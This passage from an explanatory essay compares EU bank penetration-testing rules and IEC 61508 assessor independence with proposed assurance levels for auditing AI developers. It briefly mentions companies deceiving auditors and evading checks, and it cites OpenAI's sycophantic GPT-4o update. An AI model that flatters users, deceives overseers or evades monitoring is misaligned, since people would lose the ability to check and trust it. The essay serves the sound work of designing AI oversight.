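- banks whose failure could damage the wider financial system
- payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years
- the largest electronic trading venues and insurers
- clearing houses and central securities depositories

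A public authority can exempt a company on the list if its risks don't justify a test, or add a company that isn't on the list. It considers, for example, how easily customers could switch providers and how much the company relies on outside technology suppliers. Microsoft, by contrast, decides for itself which products its central team will test.

The Act requires a company to be tested at least every three years, though the authority can ask for more or fewer tests (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022).

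Each test begins with a study of who might attack the company and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The company must hire an outside firm for this study, even if its own staff will carry out the attack. The head of the small team managing the test then chooses at least three scenarios, and the testers spend at least 12 weeks on the attack.

The staff defending the systems don't know about the test, because they might be more alert than usual if they did. If the testers get stuck, the managing team can give them help, such as access to an internal network, so they can test the later stages of an attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the company submits a plan for fixing the faults.

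A company needs the authority's approval to use internal testers. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the company or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. The company must still hire external testers for every third test. The European Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so adding an outsider to the company's own team doesn't meet this requirement.

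For example, a payment company that hired outsiders in 2026 could use its own staff in 2029 and 2032, but it would have to hire outsiders again in 2035, nine years after the last external test. The Act as adopted in 2022 is stricter for banks that the EU classes as significant, which the European Central Bank supervises. They may use only external testers, so outsiders must test them at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval.

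The company chooses its external testers, but it can't hire a team that the authority considers unqualified. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. The regulation allows exceptions when qualified people aren't available, if the company takes steps to reduce the resulting risks. It is too early to judge whether the rotation works, because a company on the normal schedule won't reach its third test under these rules until the 2030s.

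### Four assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues proposed a graded system for AI in January 2026, in work led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
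|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API for at least a few weeks, plus some company documents | A three-week test found no sign that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out, or a hidden model |
| AAL-2, moderate | Internal records, some training logs and staff interviews over several months | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release process | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
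| AAL-3, high | All models, decisions and relevant staff over several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

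The requirements for independence also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must also wait before moving between auditing and jobs at the companies they audit, and they can't depend too heavily on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Only AAL-1 was feasible in January 2026, though Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year.

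METR's autumn study of Anthropic used interviews and company data, which gave it some features of AAL-2, but it mainly covered the speed of AI research rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra was much shorter than even an AAL-1 audit.

A SIL describes how reliable a safety function needs to be, while an AAL describes how much an auditor has checked. An auditor working at AAL-3 could therefore conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

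The proposal also matches the examiner to the danger less closely than the industrial table does. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Two companies with equally advanced models could therefore get the same level of audit even if one model were much better at cyberattacks.

### Why neither system fits AI exactly

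An assessor can check a boiler's cut-off valve against its specification, which might require the valve to close within two seconds at a certain temperature. Nobody can write a comparable specification covering everything a general-purpose model can do. OpenAI, for instance, did not know that GPT-4 could encrypt text until testers discovered it.

Engineers normally know a system's safety integrity level (SIL) before they choose who will assess its design, but an AI developer often learns a model's risk tier from the tests themselves. If only an outside virologist would recognise a dangerous ability, the developer must hire one before it knows whether the model has that ability.

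The IEC 61508 draft offers a partial solution. For some stages of a project, including the initial hazard analysis, how independent the assessor should be depends on what would happen if the safety system failed. If very many people would die, the draft recommends an independent organisation. Under a similar rule, if a model might cause thousands of deaths should its safeguards fail, the developer would need an independent organisation to help assess it before settling its tier. Somebody would still have to decide which models might cause that much harm, but identifying a possible catastrophe is easier than proving that a model can cause one.

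The banking schedule is a worse fit for AI models because they are replaced often, while a payment service can stay much the same for years. At the pace of its recent Fable releases, Anthropic would release about 14 versions between two bank-style tests. If testers had started a 12-week attack on the day Fable 5 came out, they would have finished on the day its successor replaced it.

However, some parts of an AI company change more slowly than its models, such as the system for detecting abusive accounts, the procedure for responding to incidents and the people who decide on releases. Tests of these parts could follow a schedule closer to the banks'. For example, an outside team could open ordinary accounts and spend 12 weeks trying to get help with a simulated cyberattack, without the company's monitoring staff knowing about the test. The company would learn how long its staff took to notice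 and close the accounts, and a new model released halfway through wouldn't necessarily spoil the result.

Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work in a similar way. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release when they happen, and use software to monitor changes in a deployed system continuously. The company could then change its incident procedure without bringing virologists back, and it wouldn't have to rely on a yearly audit of management to test its latest model.

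### Rules that AI developers could adopt

The easiest rule to copy is a fixed minimum of independence. A developer could state that any model in its highest risk tier needs an external evaluator, and publish its reasons for any exception. OpenAI promises outside tests only when they are feasible. Most new frontier models would also count as complex, novel and unstandardised, so under the industrial rule they would usually need the more independent of two possible assessors.

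Financial independence would be harder for AI auditors because few companies develop frontier models. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a possible threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. AI auditors would probably need clients outside frontier AI, another source of money or a higher limit.

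Developers could also adopt the rotation of internal and external testers, but they would have to count tests rather than years. If a developer ran an expert test every three months and hired outsiders for every third one, outsiders would test every nine months. As in banking, an internal team with one outside member wouldn't count as external. The outside team should also change from time to time, since different testers find different faults. When the developer's own staff run a test, an outside expert could write the attack scenarios, which takes much less time than the full test.

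The industrial rule on modifications could help AI developers decide when experts need to return. Before authorising a change to a system, a company must complete an analysis of how the change could affect safety. That analysis determines how much of the earlier work the company must repeat. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that loosened only its biology filter could ask biologists to attack the new filter without repeating its cybersecurity tests. A rule based only on gains in ability might not cover this change.

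The analysis must also consider other changes under way at the same time. The parts of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Such a requirement would have given the company a reason to look for harmful interactions among them before launch, though it might still have missed the problem.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger rule, under which an audit's conclusion would lose some or all of its validity after a material change. The auditor would state in advance which model version, safeguards and form of release the conclusion covered. But nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. If the threshold were too low, constant retesting would use up experts' time, and if it were too high, an old audit could cover a very different model.

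A developer that judges its own changes also has an interest in calling them small. IEC 61508 reduces this problem by applying its independence rules to modifications as well as new systems. Where a failure could kill very many people, the standard's 1997 draft recommends that an independent organisation also assess how the company handled the change. An AI company could let an outside evaluator review its reasons for skipping a test and require the test anyway. The review might take a day or two.
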